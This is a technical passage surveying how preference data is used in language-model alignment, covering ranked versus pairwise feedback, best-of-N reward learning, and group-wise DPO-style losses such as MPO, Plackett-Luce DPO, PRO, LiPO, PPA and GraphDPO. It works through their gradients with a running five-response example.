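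Ranked feedback removes the obstacle. If the learner sees the top $m$ items in order, the lower limit on the number of rounds falls by a factor of $m$, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that come close to it. The information calculation also shows a gain, because each further place in the ranking adds another choice. With five responses of equal quality, the winner alone gives as much information as 1.6 pairwise comparisons, the top two in order give as much as 3.1, and the full ranking gives as much as 5.4.

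Both results count judgments, not responses, and larger sets also require generating more responses. Each four-way pick that Ziegler and colleagues collected gave at most about as much information as 1.5 independent pairs. Splitting the same four responses into two separate pairs would have given slightly more information, but required two judgments instead of one.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found a similar difference in simulations based on human ratings of words. Their algorithm learned to tell positive words from negative ones. It needed 468 questions to reach 75% accuracy when the annotator selected one word out of four and labeled it, but only 191 when the annotator ranked all four. The ranking questions also revealed whether each of the four words was positive, so the order was not the only source of the improvement.

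Asking for the worst response as well as the best recovers most of the information in a full ranking. When five responses have equal scores, knowing the best and worst provides 2.36 of the full ranking's 2.72 units of information, or 87%. With four responses the figure is 93%. This helps explain why best-worst scaling, the format Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested, works well.

The 87% depends on knowing that A beat all four other responses and that E lost to all of them. A loss can use those facts only if the developer keeps the three responses in the middle. A typical DPO dataset discards them and stores A and E as an ordinary pair, so the 87% does not mean that this pair is nearly as good as the full ranking.

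### When responses are near-duplicates

Everything so far relies on the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that adding a third option never changes the relative chances of picking the first two. This assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is a well-known weakness. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a guess at someone's favourite pet. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, so the options "dog" and "cat" each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If "feline" is added, a model that gives all three options the same score predicts that the share choosing "dog" will fall to a third. In reality, cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", and half the people would still choose "dog".

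Samples from one language model often resemble each other in this way. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. Labellers choose among two nearly identical answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. Each popular answer wins 30% of the time and the unpopular one wins 40%. A reward model that fits these shares will give the unpopular answer the highest score, by a margin of $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29. If labellers had compared one answer of each kind, the popular kind would have won 60% of the time and the reward model would have learned the right order.

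Xu and colleagues also proved that the problem can get worse as a policy improves. If the policy mostly produces the popular kind of answer, most answers in a set are of that kind and split the votes. With very large sets, the reward model scores the unpopular kind higher whenever the popular kind's share of the policy's answers exceeds the share of people who prefer it. In their simulation, 60% of people preferred one kind and the model produced it 80% of the time. Training on pairs led to a policy that consistently gave the popular kind, while training on larger sets led to one that consistently gave the unpopular kind.

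They then tested a real reward model on one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators and chose its own kind of answer about 70% of the time. When each of the 800 training comparisons contained one answer from each model, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of tests. With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, that figure fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

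This is strong evidence against fitting a Plackett-Luce choice to the winner alone, at least where responses come in clusters. It is weaker evidence against using full rankings, which the experiment did not include. In the earlier case with two popular answers and one unpopular answer, suppose each person ranks their preferred kind first and orders near-identical answers at random. Fitting the full Plackett-Luce likelihood to these rankings puts the popular kind ahead, but predicts that it would win 67% of direct comparisons instead of the true 60%. Splitting the same rankings into pairs gives exactly 60%.

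Splitting may therefore be worthwhile because it protects against duplicates, even though it loses a few percent of the information under ideal conditions. The example uses a single prompt with a deliberately lopsided mix of answers, so it cannot show how often duplicates cause this problem in practice. Developers can also reduce the problem by removing near-identical responses before labeling.

### What a best-of-N pair teaches

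Datasets like those of Zephyr and *SimPO* pair the best response with one other, so the selection affects what a model learns. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the scores a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that every response has a true quality and that the judge always identifies the best of the N samples, so the labels have none of the randomness in the Plackett-Luce model.

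Their analysis starts with a version that is simpler than anything developers use. The chosen response is the best of N samples, and the rejected response is a fresh sample that has nothing to do with those N. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss then leads to the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model generates the response, $P_{\text{best of }N}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the response is the best of N, and $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. A response scores highly if selection makes it much more common. These scores always rank responses correctly by quality.

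The formula simplifies when no single response is very probable. The score is then close to $(N-1)\ln q$ plus a constant, where $q$ is the response's quantile, meaning the share of the model's responses that are no better than it. The difference in scores between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is therefore about $(N-1)\times 0.59$. With N = 2 this is 0.59, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-ranked response a 64% chance of winning. With N = 4 it is 1.8, or 85%, and with N = 16 it is 8.8, or near certainty.

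The quality of the responses is the same in all three cases, and only the method of building the dataset differs. The learned score also depends on a response's rank among the model's own responses, not on how much better it is than the others, so a prompt whose responses are nearly equal in quality produces the same spread of scores as one with excellent and terrible responses.

In practice, both responses in a pair come from the same N samples, so the chosen one is always better than the rejected one, whether the pair is best-versus-random or best-versus-worst. The Bradley-Terry model can give a response a 100% chance of winning only if its score is infinitely higher. The loss therefore keeps falling as the scores move apart, and no finite scores minimize it unless the reward model's design limits their size.

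The independent version avoids this because its rejected response is sometimes better than the chosen one. A fresh sample beats the best of N others with probability $1/(N+1)$, which is one in three for N = 2 and one in nine for N = 8. These apparent mistakes keep the learned scores finite, but they become rarer as N grows, which makes the independent version more like the practical one.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that, for reward models with bounded scores, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random pairs. For best-versus-worst pairs, they compare with a version in which the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N samples, and the difference shrinks exponentially, as $\rho^N$ with $\rho$ below 1. With N = 16, this second bound may guarantee almost nothing for a language model. In the proof, $\rho$ is close to 1 if the single best or single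 worst possible response is improbable, and a language model rarely gives any exact wording of a long answer a substantial probability.

### Margin and connectivity

Increasing N has two opposite effects on how quickly a reward model learns. The first is that margins grow. For the version with an independent rejected response, the margin between responses $y$ and $y'$ is

$$N\ln\frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')}+B_N$$

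where $F$ is the exact form of the quantile and $B_N$ stays within fixed limits as N grows. The margin thus grows linearly with N. Wider margins help because a reward model always estimates scores with some error, and an error changes the order of two responses only if it exceeds the margin between them.

The second effect is a loss of connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the comparisons that matter in later use. As N grows, the chosen response increasingly comes from the top of the range. With a finite set of possible responses, best-versus-random training eventually compares the top response with each of the others but never the others with each other. Best-versus-worst training approaches a single comparison between the two extremes. For example, training only on A versus E does not determine the order of B, C and D.

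Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by taking two possible reward functions, $f$ and $g$, and asking how visible their disagreements are:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

$\Delta f$ is the margin that $f$ assigns to a pair. The numerator averages over training pairs and the denominator over test pairs, and the infimum selects the worst case. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward functions can assign almost the same margins to the training pairs and still assign different margins to the test pairs.

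Extra labels do little to make up for comparisons missing from the data. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that trusts the estimated scores falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. Lowering the estimated scores of responses that the data barely cover fixed this failure. They argue that the penalty for drifting from the reference model serves a similar purpose in RLHF.

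Pukdee and colleagues do not fully prove that connectivity declines as N grows. For the version with an independent rejected response, their lower bound shrinks exponentially with N, but their upper bound is the sum of a shrinking term and one that does not depend on N. For the version that pairs the best response with an independent worst response, the upper bound does not shrink. Connectivity could therefore level off without contradicting the theorems. Their measurements are better evidence of a decline, since connectivity fell as N increased on both synthetic data and language-model responses.

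Margin and connectivity both appear in a lower limit on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Let $G$ be the gap between the logarithms of two test responses' quantiles, ignoring its sign. For any positive threshold $k$, accuracy is with high probability at least

$$P_{\text{test}}\big(G\ge k+b/N\big)-\frac{D\,C(n)}{\lambda\,(Nk)^2}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose quantiles differ enough. The second is the effect of estimation error. $C(n)$ shrinks as the number of training pairs $n$ grows, and $D$ and $b$ are constants. A larger $N$ reduces the error term through $N^2$ and increases it through $\lambda$.

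Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more prompts when labels are plentiful. The formula supports diminishing returns from a large N, since the whole error term becomes small when n is large. It gives less reason to expect a small N to outperform a large one. The number of pairs enters only through $C(n)$, so additional pairs reduce the error term by roughly the same proportion whatever N is.

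### Tests on synthetic and real data

The synthetic test used 16 items whose true scores came from a small neural network. Training pairs came from the version with an independent rejected response, and test pairs were spread evenly over all the items. With little data, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at n = 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. Pukdee and colleagues had predicted this crossover, and the test conditions suit the theory well.

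For the test on real text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, acted as the judge. The researchers then trained a new reward model on best-versus-random or best-versus-worst pairs, keeping its language model frozen and updating only a linear layer on top. When there were few pairs, a larger N again helped, and best-versus-worst pairs worked better than best-versus-random pairs. With many pairs, the two kinds performed about equally well.

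The crossover did not appear, as accuracy with a small N caught up with accuracy with a large N but never exceeded it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses. The practical benefit of a small N was therefore that it needed fewer generated responses to reach the same accuracy. Training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16, but with half as many generated responses.

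Whether the first option saves labelling depends on what counts as a label. Pukdee and colleagues write that a tournament can find the best of N responses with at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout tournament among 16 responses has four rounds and 15 matches, because every response except the winner must lose once.

| | N = 16, n = 2,048 | N = 2, n = 8,192 |
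|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Judgments, if a labeller picks the best of N in one step | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Judgments, if a labeller compares two responses at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

A large N thus reduces the number of labels needed only if people can pick the best of 16 responses in one step. That may be realistic for images, the example Pukdee and colleagues give, but it is much harder for long answers. If labellers compare responses two at a time, N = 2 reaches the same accuracy as N = 16 with about a quarter as many judgments and half as many responses.

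The same experiment also leaves out disagreement between judges. Skywork-Reward-V2 both selected the training pairs and determined the correct answers in the test, so any of its mistakes that the new reward model learned would be scored as correct. Human labels would contain errors, and the test does not show whether a large N would make them more or less harmful.

The margin between two responses grows faster if the model often generates responses of intermediate quality, so Pukdee and colleagues proposed generating more responses that fall between the ones that are most important to tell apart. In a final set of tests, with N = 4 and 512 pairs, they made responses in a chosen range of quality more or less common. On safety prompts, accuracy improved most when they added responses around the 15th percentile of quality, and fell substantially when they added responses around the 85th. This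 fits their prediction that mediocre responses help to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

The results on mathematics and general prompts are harder to interpret. On grade-school mathematics problems, removing middling responses raised accuracy, although the original advice was to include many nearly correct solutions. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model's solutions were already strong, so even its middling ones were better than the wrong answers in the test. On general prompts, adding responses from the middle or upper range lowered accuracy, but the spread of scores differed only slightly between the best and worst mixtures.

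All of these tests measure how well a reward model orders pairs of responses. Pukdee and colleagues deliberately study only reward learning and leave open how N affects a policy trained on the same data.

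## Loss functions that train on every response

DPO trains a policy on two responses at a time. Since 2023, researchers have published many losses that train the policy on all K responses to a prompt. These losses differ mainly in the labels they need. Some work with a set of good responses and a set of bad ones, while others need a ranking or numerical scores.

Most of these losses use the same implicit scores as DPO, written here as $s_A$ to $s_E$ for the five responses in the running example. An update raises a response's score if the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is negative, and lowers it if the derivative is positive. The larger the derivative's magnitude, the stronger the push. *GroupDPO* compares losses by these derivatives, using one coefficient per response.

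Before the first update, every implicit score is zero. DPO on the pair (A, E) gives A a derivative of −0.5, E a derivative of +0.5, and B, C and D derivatives of zero. The probabilities of B, C and D may still change, because all responses depend on the same model parameters, but the loss does not control whether they rise or fall.

### Losses for a good set and a bad set

The simplest labels divide the responses into a good set $\mathcal G$ and a bad set $\mathcal B$, with no order inside either. Mathematics problems produce such labels because a final answer is either right or wrong. For other prompts, *GroupDPO* scores the responses with a reward model, puts the top ones in the good set and the bottom ones in the bad set, then discards the scores. In the running example, A and B are good, D and E are bad, and C is left out.

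All-pairs DPO averages the DPO loss over every combination of a good response and a bad one:

$$L_{\text{all-pairs}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal G||\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Here that means the four pairs A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E. If a developer instead drew one of these pairs at random for each prompt and trained on it with DPO, the average gradient would be the same. *GroupDPO* proves that the all-pairs gradient varies less around that average, because it doesn't depend on which pair is drawn. The proof doesn't cover best-versus-worst pairs, whose average gradient points in a different direction.

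The mean-margin loss makes a single comparison between the average scores of the two sets:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(\bar s_{\mathcal G}-\bar s_{\mathcal B}\big)$$

The softmax loss, which researchers first developed for recommendation systems, compares each good response with all the bad ones together:

$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}e^{s_j}}$$

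Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss, MPO, that compares the sets as wholes. Suppose one response is drawn from the whole group, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. MPO maximizes the chance that it comes from the good set:

$$L_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal G\cup\mathcal B}e^{s_i}}$$

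With all scores at zero, all-pairs, mean-margin and MPO give the same derivatives, −0.25 for A and B and +0.25 for D and E. The softmax loss gives −1/3 and +1/3. Its derivatives are larger because it compares each good response with both D and E at once, so the good response starts with a one in three chance of being preferred instead of one in two. The direction is the same, and a lower learning rate would largely remove the difference.

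The losses begin to differ once the scores do. Suppose that after some training A and D have risen to +1, while B and E have fallen to −1, so that one good and one bad response have risen and one of each has fallen. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score of +1 means that the response has become about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Over 500 tokens, this takes only a 2% increase in the probability of each token.

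| Loss | A (good, +1) | B (good, −1) | D (bad, +1) | E (bad, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| All-pairs | −0.15 | −0.35 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Softmax | −0.27 | −0.45 | +0.63 | +0.08 |
| MPO | −0.44 | −0.06 | +0.44 | +0.06 |

The mean-margin loss gives the same derivatives as at the start, because the two averages are still equal. Its derivatives don't depend on which responses are in the wrong place. The all-pairs loss pushes hardest on B and D, the two responses most out of order. The softmax loss also pushes hardest on these two, but puts more weight on D, the bad response that the policy currently favours.

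MPO, by contrast, pushes A up further and gives almost no weight to B. Its numerator is a sum, so one very high score can keep the loss low, however low the other good responses score. This may not matter if the good responses are interchangeable, but it could be a drawback for a developer who wants the policy to keep producing several kinds of good answer.

None of the four losses uses the ranking of responses within a set, so A and B count as equally good, although a labeller would prefer A 69% of the time. The losses also don't use the size of the difference between good and bad responses.

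### Adding scores to MPO

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a weighted form of MPO for responses that have numerical quality scores. It puts every response above the group's average score in the good set and the rest in the bad set. It then adds a bonus to each implicit score, in proportion to the response's distance from the average:

$$s'_i=s_i+\alpha_w\,\big|S_i-\bar S\big|$$

$S_i$ is the quality score, $\bar S$ is the average score for the prompt, and $\alpha_w$ sets the strength of the weighting. The MPO loss then uses $s'_i$ in place of $s_i$. The weighting is meant to give outliers more influence, since a response near the average may have landed above or below it by chance.

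In the running example, the average is 0.8, so A, B and C are good and D and E are bad. Unweighted MPO would start with a derivative of −0.13 for each good response and +0.20 for each bad one. With $\alpha_w$ at 1, the derivatives become −0.26 for A, −0.12 for B, −0.10 for C, +0.13 for D and +0.35 for E. A and E now account for most of the total magnitude, but C still contributes.

The weighting can also have the opposite effect, because a bonus for a good response raises the good set's share of the total before the policy has learned anything, which leaves less for the loss to correct. If one response scores 1 and four others score 0, unweighted MPO gives the best one a starting derivative of −0.80. The weighted version gives it −0.69, although it is the clearest outlier in the group.

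### Rankings split into pairs

With a full ranking, a developer can decide which of the K(K−1)/2 comparisons to use. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, set several options side by side. One compares the best response with each of the others:

$$L_{\text{best-vs-rest}}=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\log\sigma(s_1-s_j)$$

Responses are numbered from best to worst here. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is the average loss of a dataset that pairs the best response with another chosen at random, as Zephyr's does. Its gradient starts at −0.5 for the best response, A, and +0.125 for each of the other four, so on average such a dataset pushes the second-best response down as hard as the worst.

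Averaging the DPO loss over all ten comparisons avoids this. The derivatives from A to E become −0.2, −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.2. C's derivative is zero at the start because C wins two comparisons and loses two.

RRHF, a method from 2023 whose name stands for "rank responses to align language models with human feedback", also compares all pairs. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses a hinge loss like that of a related method, SLiC. They tested this version, which uses implicit scores so that every loss in their comparison scores responses in the same way:

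$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i\succ j}\max\big(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

The gradient of a hinge loss is constant until the better response leads by a fixed margin, here 1, and is zero after that. The gradient of the DPO loss shrinks gradually as the lead grows and never quite reaches zero. The hinge loss therefore doesn't train the policy to widen gaps that are already large enough. But it doesn't account for how much better one response is than another, so a mistake between D and E counts as much as one between A and B.

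### Plackett-Luce DPO

Putting implicit scores into the Plackett-Luce model's series of choices gives the ranking form of DPO:

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=j}^{K}e^{s_i}}$$

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *LiPO* that the DPO paper mentions this form but reports no experiments with it. When all scores are zero, a choice among $m$ responses gives the winner a derivative of $-(1-1/m)$ and each loser a derivative of $+1/m$. A wins the first choice and then leaves, so its total is −0.80. B loses the first choice and wins the second, so its total is 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55. E loses all four choices.

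| Loss on the full ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, averaged over all ten pairs | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.22 | +0.28 | +1.28 |

The overall size of the Plackett-Luce numbers matters little, because they come from a sum, not an average. The important difference is in their relative sizes. Plackett-Luce DPO pushes the worst response down 1.6 times as hard as it lifts the best, and it also lifts C, the middle response. The pairwise version is symmetrical.

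The imbalance grows with the length of the ranking. The best response takes part in only one choice, so its derivative cannot go below −1. The worst takes part in all of them, and its derivative is $H_K-1$, where $H_K$ is the harmonic number from the information calculation. This is 1.83 for nine responses and 2.38 for sixteen. Switching from pairs to long rankings therefore also shifts the emphasis of training towards suppressing bad answers.

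Plackett-Luce DPO has two other limitations. It uses only the order of the responses, so it treats three with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 (an example from Liu, Qin and colleagues). It also needs a strict order even when responses are equally good. If A, B and C were all correct answers to a mathematics problem, an arbitrary rule would have to rank them, and the third would get about a quarter of the push that the first gets.

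### PRO

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, arrived at the same series of choices from a different direction. They extended the pairwise loss to one winner against many losers, repeated it down the ranking, and then noticed that the result had the form of the Plackett-Luce model. Their method, PRO, has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy:

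$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. Averaging keeps long responses from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens.

In its basic form PRO also ignores how much better one response is than another. Song and colleagues therefore added a version for responses with reward-model scores. In each choice, it multiplies a losing response's $\ell_i$ by the gap between its reward and the winner's, and the winner's own $\ell_j$ by the largest of those gaps. Writing $g_{ji}$ for the gap between responses $j$ and $i$, the loss is

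$$L_{\text{PRO}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{g_j^{\max}\ell_j}}{e^{g_j^{\max}\ell_j}+\sum_{i>j}e^{g_{ji}\ell_i}}$$

The penalty is meant to grow with how much worse a response is than the winner. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents PRO with this scaling and says that it stabilizes training.

The scaling works as intended only if the responses are probable enough. Log-probabilities are negative, so a larger gap also shrinks a losing response's term in the denominator. The downward push on a losing response is proportional to $g\,e^{g\ell}$, which grows with the gap only until the gap reaches $1/|\ell|$. Suppose every response in the running example has an average log-probability of −0.3, or about 74% per token. In the first choice, the push rises from 0.21 on B to 0.39 on E, as intended. If the average log-probability is −1 instead, or about 37% per token, the push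 falls from 0.31 on B to 0.17 on E.

### LiPO's weighted pairs

LiPO treats preference training as a form of learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to put the most relevant documents first. Search engines care more about the top of a list than the bottom, and a standard measure of their quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), reflects this. For responses with quality labels $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1,

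$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_i)},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1$$

$G_i$ is called the gain, and $\text{rank}_i$ is the response's position when all K responses are sorted by the policy's current implicit scores. A good response gets full weight in first place, 63% in second and 39% in fifth.

The variant that Liu, Qin and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, is all-pairs DPO with a weight on each pair:

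$$L_{\text{LiPO}}=-\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_j)}\right|$$

The weight is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. Although the formula is a sum over pairs, each weight also depends on the other responses, because they help determine the pair's ranks.

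Liu, Qin and colleagues use a reward model to compare every pair of responses, and label each response with its average probability of winning. In the running example, the Bradley-Terry table gives A to E labels of 0.74, 0.58, 0.54, 0.41 and 0.23, counting a response against itself as a half. If the policy currently ranks the responses correctly, the pair A–E has a weight of 0.30 and the pair B–C only 0.006. A–B and D–E have almost the same difference in gain, but A–B has nine times the weight because A and B are at the top of the ranking.

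This addresses both complaints about Plackett-Luce DPO. The size of the difference between labels now matters, and tied responses drop out because the sum covers only pairs with different labels. However, the method relies more on the labels' accuracy, since an overconfident reward model now affects the weights as well as the order. At the start of training, all the implicit scores are equal, so the ranks are undefined and the first set of weights depends on how the software breaks ties.

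### PPA's ranking-metric loss

LiPO takes its weights from DCG but still trains on pairs. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), which Zhao and colleagues propose, is designed to maximize the metric itself, in a normalized form called NDCG. NDCG divides DCG by its highest possible value, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With the labels above, a policy that swapped A and B would score 0.956, while one that swapped D and E would score 0.995.

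NDCG is hard to train on directly. It changes only when two responses swap places, so a small change in the scores usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. PPA replaces the exact sorting of responses with a soft version called NeuralSort. Instead of assigning each response to one position, NeuralSort produces a table $\hat P$ whose entries are the probabilities that each response belongs in each position. The loss is then

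$$L_{\text{PPA}}=-\frac{1}{\text{maxDCG}}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\big(\text{scale}(\hat P)\,G\big)_j}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

where $\big(\text{scale}(\hat P)\,G\big)_j$ is the expected gain of whichever response ends up in position $j$. The scaling step adjusts the table so that each response's probabilities add up to one across the positions. Without it, some responses would count more than once and others less.

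A temperature controls how soft the sorting is. At a low temperature, the loss closely matches true NDCG, including its flat stretches with no gradient and the steps between them. At a high temperature, the loss is smooth but no longer approximates NDCG accurately.

With all scores at zero and a temperature of 1, the table is uniform, and the derivative for each response is proportional to the difference between its gain and the group's average. In the running example, the derivatives are −0.10, −0.03, −0.01, +0.04 and +0.10. PPA therefore starts by using the sizes of the labels as well as their order. Once the order is right, it mostly ignores how far apart the implicit scores are, because a wider gap improves the metric very little.

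Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes PPA better than DPO at correcting pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order. Their proof assumes that training on NDCG raises the better response relative to the worse one more reliably than DPO does. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so the evidence for PPA has to come from experiments.

### GraphDPO: ties and incomparable responses

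Automatic checks often produce labels that are more detailed than a split into two sets but less detailed than a full ranking. If a program has to pass ten tests, several attempts may pass all ten, several may pass six and the rest none. Two attempts may also each pass six tests but not the same six, so it is hard to say that either is better. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a loss for such cases, called GraphDPO, in *Beyond Pairs*. It represents the responses as a graph, with an arrow from each response to every worse one.

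Let $\mathcal D_i$ be the set of responses worse than response $i$, and $m$ the number of responses that have at least one worse response. The loss is

$$L_{\text{graph}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,\mathcal D_i\neq\emptyset}\left[-s_i+\log\Big(e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal D_i}e^{s_j}\Big)\right]$$

Each term represents a choice in which response $i$ should be chosen over every response ranked below it. Tied and incomparable responses have no arrow between them, so they are never compared with each other.

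GraphDPO's formula includes two of the earlier losses as special cases. For a strict ranking, its terms are the successive choices of the Plackett-Luce model, so GraphDPO equals Plackett-Luce DPO divided by K−1. For a good set and a bad set, GraphDPO equals the softmax loss. With A and B tied at the top, C in the middle, and D and E tied at the bottom, the loss falls between these two cases. The derivatives at the start of training are then −0.25 each for A and B, −0.06 for C, and +0.28 each for D and E.

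GraphDPO prevents ties from causing arbitrary differences, but it keeps Plackett-Luce's emphasis on the worst responses. Liu, Sun and colleagues show that the downward push on a response grows with the number of responses ranked above it. They see this as a useful curriculum that corrects the clearest failures before the finer distinctions. The push weakens as a response's score falls, because the response's share of each choice shrinks exponentially. GraphDPO ignores the size of the differences between levels. It treats a program that passes six tests as worse than one that passes ten, just as it would if the program had passed nine.

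When the responses fall into ranked classes, computing the loss takes a number of steps proportional to K, the number of responses. The algorithm adds up the exponentials of the scores within each class, then works from the worst class upwards, keeping a running total of the sums for all lower classes. Each response's term needs only its own score and that total. Eight programs in classes of two, three and three form 21 pairs in which one program outranks the other, but the algorithm computes only three class sums.

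This speed currently matters little in practice, because running the language model on each response takes far longer than combining the scores. Liu, Sun and colleagues looped over the pairs in their experiments because the extra time was negligible with nine responses or fewer.

Liu, Sun and colleagues used ranked classes in all their experiments, grouping programs that passed the same number of tests. Ranked classes can't represent every partial order. If X is better than Z but neither can be compared with Y, then Y would have to share a class with both, which is impossible because X and Z are in different classes. The formula still works in that case, with computation that grows with the number of arrows, but they did not test it.

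### What the losses become with two responses

When a prompt has one good and one bad response, all-pairs, mean-margin, softmax, both forms of MPO, Plackett-Luce DPO and GraphDPO reduce exactly to DPO. Weighted MPO reduces to DPO because two responses are always equally far from their average, so their bonuses cancel. LiPO-λ becomes DPO with a weight on each pair that depends on the difference between the labels. If the labels only record which response won, every pair has the same weight, and LiPO-λ equals DPO up to a constant factor.

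PRO does not reduce to DPO, because it has no reference model. Its reward-scaled version becomes the DPO formula with implicit scores replaced by average log-probabilities multiplied by the reward gap. The hinge loss and PPA differ from DPO in how mistakes affect the gradient. The table gives the derivative for the better response, where $d$ is that response's implicit score minus the worse one's. The constant $c$ depends on the two labels, and PPA's temperature is 1.

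| Loss | Form with two responses | Badly wrong (d = −3) | Undecided (d = 0) | Clearly right (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(d) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| PPA | −c σ(d), plus a constant | −0.05c | −0.25c | −0.05c |

DPO and the hinge loss produce large gradients on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. PPA's gradients on these pairs are no larger than on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, and are largest when the policy scores the two responses almost equally. This could help if badly misranked pairs tend to be labelling errors, since the policy would learn less from them. If the labels are right, however, PPA does little to correct the policy's worst mistakes.

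### Why developers add a likelihood term

Every loss above that uses implicit scores depends only on the differences between them, so its derivatives with respect to those scores add up to zero. The loss can therefore fall while every response in the group becomes less probable, as can also happen with DPO on a single pair.

*GroupDPO* tracked the effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. The implicit scores of the good responses dropped substantially under all-pairs, mean-margin, softmax and MPO alike. The usual remedy is to add a term that rewards the policy for making a good response more probable in absolute terms:

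$$L_{\text{likelihood}}=-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the loss for ordinary imitation training, with $\alpha$ as its weight. Adding it largely prevented the drop.

The likelihood term's effect is easy to compare with the other derivatives because *GroupDPO* also divides implicit scores by response length. The term adds a constant $-\alpha/\beta$ to the derivative of a good response. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 2, the derivatives for DPO on the pair A–E would start at −1.0 for A and, as before, +0.5 for E. They no longer cancel, which leaves a net upward push. Unlike the preference loss, the likelihood term doesn't fade as the gap widens, but its strength relative to that loss depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 15$, the highest value *GroupDPO* tried, the same $\alpha$ adds only −0.07.

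Song and colleagues included such a term in PRO for a slightly different reason, to keep the policy's replies fluent. They applied it only to the top-ranked response and increased its weight with the length of the ranking, from 0.05 for two responses to 0.8 for five. GraphDPO has no general likelihood term. It relies on a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and this penalty weakens during training. It can also add a verified solution to the group as an extra top response.

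A likelihood term also has the weakness that imitation showed in the Olmo 3 experiment, since it trains the policy to copy the good responses whether or not they are better than what the policy can already produce. A large likelihood weight is therefore easier to justify when the good responses are verified solutions or the policy's own best samples than when they come from another model.

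## Training experiments: many responses against one pair

Most experiments that test whether extra responses produce a better model train one copy with DPO on a single pair per prompt and another with a group-wise loss on four to sixteen responses, then compare their benchmark scores. Both copies usually train on the same prompts, with responses from the same scored pool. But the second copy processes two to eight times as much response text, so a higher score could come from richer comparisons or from more training text. The result also depends on which pair is used to train the first copy, since a badly chosen pair makes that copy easier to outperform.

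### Four group-wise losses under one setup

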